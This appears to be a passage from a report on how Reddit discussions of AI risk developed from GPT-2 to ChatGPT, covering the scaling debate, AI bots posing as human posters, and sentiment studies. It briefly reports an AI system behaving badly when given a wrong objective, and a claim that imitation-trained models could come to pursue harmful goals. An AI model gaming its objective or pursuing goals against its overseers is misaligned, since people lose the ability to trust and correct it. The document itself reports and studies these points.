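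Clark did connect GPT-2 with AGI, telling MIT Technology Review that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Zelikman similarly argued for practising on cases where less was at stake. This gave people who thought AGI was remote another reason to dislike the decision, because they were losing access to a useful model for practice they considered unnecessary.

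Some of the criticism extended to safety research. A writer on Zeus News accepted that OpenAI's worry about fake articles might be sincere, but accused the company of promoting the safety side of immature work. The example was an earlier OpenAI result, covered in The New York Times, showing that a system trained by trial and error will behave badly if its designers give it the wrong objective. This is a small version of the control problem. The critic didn't dispute the result but thought it was too obvious to deserve the attention.

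Grace (2017) admitted that people who worried about AI risk didn't fully understand why so many engineers disagreed with them. She was describing a survey of machine learning researchers that included a question about how far such concerns came from misunderstanding their field. The most direct description of r/MachineLearning is on an undated AI Expert Network page, which says members are critical "when yet another ‘AI will take over the world’ claim appears". The page seems to date from about 2025 and doesn't cite any threads, so it is weak evidence about 2019.

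The r/MachineLearning description now sends talk of AGI to r/singularity, but that line is probably too recent to be much evidence about the GPT-2 argument. A copy of a thread by kaxapi, *Knowledge discovery with GPT3*, preserves the subreddit's sidebar as it stood on 4 December 2020. The sidebar directed beginners and people with career questions elsewhere, much like the current description shown on The Hive Index, but it had no instruction about AGI. Its list of related subreddits included r/artificial but not r/singularity or r/ControlProblem.

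The moderators therefore seem to have added the line after December 2020, possibly after ChatGPT's release. Reddit also lets moderators write a short description separate from the sidebar, so an earlier version of the line could have appeared there. The instruction only makes AGI off topic and doesn't imply that it is impossible or harmless, but sending the subject to a forum for futurists suggests that the moderators considered it speculation rather than research.

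Some evidence points the other way, but it predates GPT-2. The 2020 sidebar still listed the January 2016 session in which Ilya Sutskever had defended early work on the control problem. It listed fifteen such sessions between 2014 and 2019, with guests including LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and the AlphaGo team, but none with a group that worked mainly on AI safety. No 2019 thread has been found in which ordinary members defended safety research.

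## GPT-3 and the argument over scale, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, less than seven months after releasing the largest version of GPT-2. Like GPT-2, it predicted the next piece of a text, but it had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many.

GPT-3 also changed how people could give a model a task. According to OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), language systems typically needed further training on thousands of examples of each new task, while a person can usually manage with a few examples or a simple instruction. GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from its prompt, the text that a user gives it to continue. If the prompt contained three answered questions about capital cities and then a fourth question, GPT-3 would continue with the fourth answer. Brown, Mann and colleagues called this few-shot learning. They also told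 GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles".

### From better prediction to AGI

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that GPT-3 was evidence about much more powerful AI. Language models had become better at prediction at a regular rate as they grew, but Branwen had thought the gains were tailing off and that going much beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size and still followed the trend.

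Branwen then argues that better prediction should matter because human writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and what people know about each other. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it has to learn these harder things to keep improving. Branwen illustrates this with rough figures for a model's average error per character, in bits.

| What the model has learned | Error per character |
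|---|---:|
| Nothing | 8 bits |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Words and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Sentences that start to make sense | about 2 |
| Text that sounds human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a human reader | about 0.7 |

Later improvements in prediction are small but hard to make. A model that always matches "she" to a woman's name gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt gains even less, but requires some understanding of how the world works. Branwen argues that gaining the last fraction of a bit requires most of what people call intelligence, and that a model as good as a person at predicting any text would have to understand it.

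Branwen had never found this convincing by itself, because it shows only that a good enough predictor would be intelligent, not that anyone could build one. Building one might require more text than exists, an impossibly large network or a different design. GPT-3 changed his mind because it had abilities nobody had built in. He argues that memorising is the easiest way to predict a small amount of text. A network can store tens of thousands of sums as a list, but the internet contains far more, and eventually it is easier to learn how to add. If the text contains enough different tasks, it also becomes easier to develop a general ability to learn new ones.

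Branwen estimated that GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train and that models with trillions of parameters would cost between $10 million and $100 million, which was a lot for a university but little for a government. If the scaling hypothesis was right, AGI might depend more on someone's willingness to pay than on new ideas.

Branwen also estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and that 1,000 times more computing power would lower it to 1.24. He seems to have mixed units, because the 3.3 is based on base-2 logarithms and the other two figures come from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by a quarter rather than half, and the projected step would reduce it by slightly more than a quarter. He admitted that he didn't know what new abilities that step would bring,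 and knew of nobody who did.

### The charge against researchers

This uncertainty is the essay's main link to AI risk. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear when they did. He asked people who saw almost no chance of AGI within a few decades whether they had predicted GPT-3 in writing, and what task or number would change their minds. Researchers, he wrote, had no coherent model of how AI progresses and mostly wanted to reassure the public and stay respectable. He called their comments on AI risk "meaningless" because they would say the same things publicly whether the scaling hypothesis was true or false.

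An appendix, which also discusses later systems, gives a more direct reason to worry. A model that learns to imitate people also learns to imitate them pursuing goals, including bad ones. Developers could therefore unintentionally build a system that plans and acts.

If researchers would offer the same reassurance in either case, their reassurance is not evidence. But Branwen supports that premise mainly by pointing out that experts had been wrong about neural networks in the mid-2010s, and people can be wrong for years while reasoning in good faith. By his own account, Branwen himself had been "highly skeptical" of scaling when he first took an interest in AI in 2004.

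The strongest case against reading so much into GPT-3 came from nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger with machine learning experience who had built a Tumblr bot on GPT-2. His post "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", written right after the announcement, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". He argued that GPT-2 had shown size mattered when few people knew it, but by 2020 everyone did.

He also doubted how much GPT-3 was learning from its prompts. On one set of language tests, a single example helped, but more made little difference. In the arithmetic tests, Brown and his co-workers gave the model 50 solved problems before each question, and nostalgebraist asked what it could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49. His best guess was that they thought the examples helped GPT-3 work out which of its existing skills to use. He found the "farduddle" test more remarkable than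 most of the others and was puzzled that they had run it only six times.

He made his most important objection in the comments under the post. Loss fell smoothly as models grew, but scores on particular tasks often didn't improve as smoothly. On many reading tests, few-shot scores had almost levelled off by 175 billion parameters. On others, the results were too noisy to show a trend. Scores on translation and some tests of common sense were still improving. Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss therefore might not predict what the model would be able to do.

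Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that larger models would have more impressive and general abilities, and that GPT-3 had confirmed this. dxu asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model of this size. Nostalgebraist said he would have expected existing trends to continue, and dxu dismissed that answer as trivial.

The exchange partly answers Branwen's charge, because nostalgebraist did say he would be impressed by a clear trend in few-shot learning with plenty of room to grow. Specialists did not all take the same reassuring line. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, said the model had no idea what it was talking about, while a reviewer quoted on NeurIPS's review page for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) called the paper "seminal".

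In a later post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist narrowed the disagreement to one premise, that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. Without that premise, the scaling argument might show that a large enough model would be an AGI, but it would give no basis for predicting when to expect one.

### r/mlscaling and the question of dates

Branwen announced r/mlscaling on LessWrong on 30 October 2020. The announcement has 21 points and no comments in *Scaling Laws*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. *ML Scaling Subreddit* lists the future of very large models among the forum's topics. That topic raises questions about dates, because if abilities come mainly from size, people can try to forecast AGI from the supply of chips, money and data without having to predict a breakthrough.

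Branwen made forecasts of this kind in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which he first posted on Reddit in May 2022, though the surviving copy doesn't name the subreddit. OpenAI had recently shown DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and DeepMind had shown Gato, a single network that could do many kinds of task. Branwen expected a successor to Gato to control robots, write code, hold conversations and fill out web forms. He thought a company with good enough agents would sell them as "employees". In 2020 he had written that DeepMind and Google Brain didn't share OpenAI's belief in the scaling hypothesis, but by 2022 both were prioritizing larger models.

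The post also lists major things that could go wrong, but these are things that could hold back scaling: hostile researchers, a weak economy and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories. He wrote that an invasion would mean forgetting about "all those 2029 AGI forecasts". The list doesn't include catastrophe caused by AI. A discussion of timelines can therefore have obvious implications for AI risk and still hardly mention it.

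The forum still had this mixture in November 2024. In a copy of */r/mlscaling* from that month, most of the nine posts are about models, benchmarks and research, but one reports a US commission's call for a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. That post drew 13 comments, more than any other but one.

There is much less evidence about r/slatestarcodex and r/singularity. Alexander took down Slate Star Codex on 23 June 2020, less than four weeks after GPT-3's announcement, so his readers' subreddit lost its main source of new essays just as the argument was starting. r/singularity gained about twice as many members in 2020 as in 2019, but yearly figures can't show how many joined because of GPT-3. Without the threads, neither fact shows what members thought of the scaling hypothesis.

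### Bots among the commenters

In October 2020 Reddit users discovered that they had been talking to a GPT-3 bot called thegentlemetre. It had posted about once a minute for more than a week on r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum with over 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) describes how people caught it. The software engineer Philip Winston suspected that GPT-3 had written the posts and said so on r/GPT3. There a user called Wiskkey noticed that they resembled the output of Philosopher AI, an app that used the model. Some posts contained the leftover label "Phil. AI:". The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed that the posts came from Philosopher AI and apparently cut off the bot's access.

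The bot's most popular post was a story about people living in elevator shafts. It also answered a question for people who had once been suicidal, writing that its parents and teachers had kept it alive. That answer earned 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies. According to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, Winston thought the quality was "incredibly good", and the pace of posting gave the bot away. It might have gone unnoticed for much longer if its operator had made it post less often.

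This was the kind of deception OpenAI had warned about when it withheld GPT-2. Somebody had apparently connected an app to a Reddit account and left it running, so it wasn't a case of an AI escaping control.

The same worry came up on r/MachineLearning in June 2022, after the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He then let the model post on the board. Fortune (2022) reported that a second wave of nine bots made 15,000 posts in 24 hours. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their knowledge or consent.

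Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, announced the model on r/MachineLearning in *This is the worst AI ever*, and a copy of the thread survives. Most of the replies were jokes. In the first comment, which received 318 points, a user reported that typing "hi" produced a racist rant and congratulated Kilcher on having "solved 4chan". A comment with 112 points mocked developers who withhold models because they might be toxic. Another user, in a comment with 19 points, found it "crazy" how easily such a model could shift political debate. When a reply with 46 points claimed that bots had been doing this on Reddit for years, that user asked for evidence. Another member recalled an old chat bot that fooled dozens of people by repeating lines from a database, without machine learning.

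These votes suggest that many readers enjoyed the stunt and that some took manipulation seriously. They are weak evidence of views on AI risk, because a model that imitates abusive posts raises the question of control only indirectly. The copy's sidebar dates from about the second half of 2023 and doesn't yet mention AGI, so the subreddit's instruction to take talk of AGI to r/singularity was probably added by the moderators after ChatGPT's release.

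### Whether the discussion changed

Individual threads can't show whether Reddit as a whole became more worried. Two studies covering many years provide better evidence, although neither was designed to measure AI risk.

Yang, Han and Diesner (2025), in *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit*, examined 26 AI-related subreddits from 2005 to early 2023. They used software to group words that tend to occur together into topics, and followed each topic over time. Discussion of self-driving cars faded, the Metaverse drew attention briefly, and discussion of workers being replaced grew. A topic they labelled "Civilization and AI" declined and came back. They also measured how deep discussions went, how widely they spread and how controversial they were. Most of the rising and returning topics scored higher on at least one of these measures, while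 the fading and short-lived ones did not.

"Civilization and AI" is the closest of these examples to AI risk, and its return would fit renewed interest in the long-term future. But the label could also cover hopes for abundance or arguments about history. Since the data end a few months after ChatGPT's release, the study mostly covers the years before it.

Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni (2026) scored 28,819 Reddit comments from March 2015 to May 2024 with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text's wording is on a scale from −1 to +1. The average score fell from +0.320 in 2015 to +0.053 in 2024. The share of negative comments rose from 31.9% before ChatGPT's release to 35.1% afterwards. The researchers concluded that direct experience of powerful AI made people more concerned.

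The average fell by a large amount, but it changed by only 3.2 percentage points around ChatGPT's release, and a before-and-after comparison can't show the cause. ChatGPT brought many new people into the discussion, so the average could have fallen even if nobody changed their mind.

General sentiment is also a poor measure of concern about AI risk. A cheerful comment about a plan to prevent human extinction would count as positive, and a complaint about a useless chatbot as negative. The main concerns in this sample were facial recognition, biased algorithms, AI ethics and misinformation on social media. People can become much angrier about these without thinking about whether AI might escape human control.

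The preprint *AI as a threat?* studied ChatGPT's effect with a stronger method, synthetic control, which combines comparison groups to estimate what would have happened without the release. It found that the release did affect public perception, but its subject was the threat to jobs, so it doesn't fill the gap either.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That May, Branwen had predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and in a later note he called this his most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT was a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page, and he thought nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular that would make it. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

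*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) draws on 33,912 Reddit comments posted between the day ChatGPT launched and 8 June 2023, found by searching for terms such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "AI". The results cover more than first reactions, since GPT-4 was released in March. r/singularity supplied 6,797 comments, a fifth of the total and far more than any other subreddit. r/slatestarcodex came tenth, with 665 comments from 275 people, and r/MachineLearning and r/ControlProblem were not in the top ten. Only 853 comments came from r/ChatGPT, a forum about the product itself, so the search probably missed a great deal and the rankings are rough.

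The largest topic was whether AI could be conscious or intelligent, with 1,488 comments, more of them negative than positive. AGI and the GPT models had 701 comments, and job automation had 581. Comments about AGI and about AI's potential impact on society were more often positive than negative. None of the ten largest topics was specifically about catastrophe or loss of control, but those ten covered only 29% of the comments, and the search terms did not include "alignment", "extinction" or "control problem".
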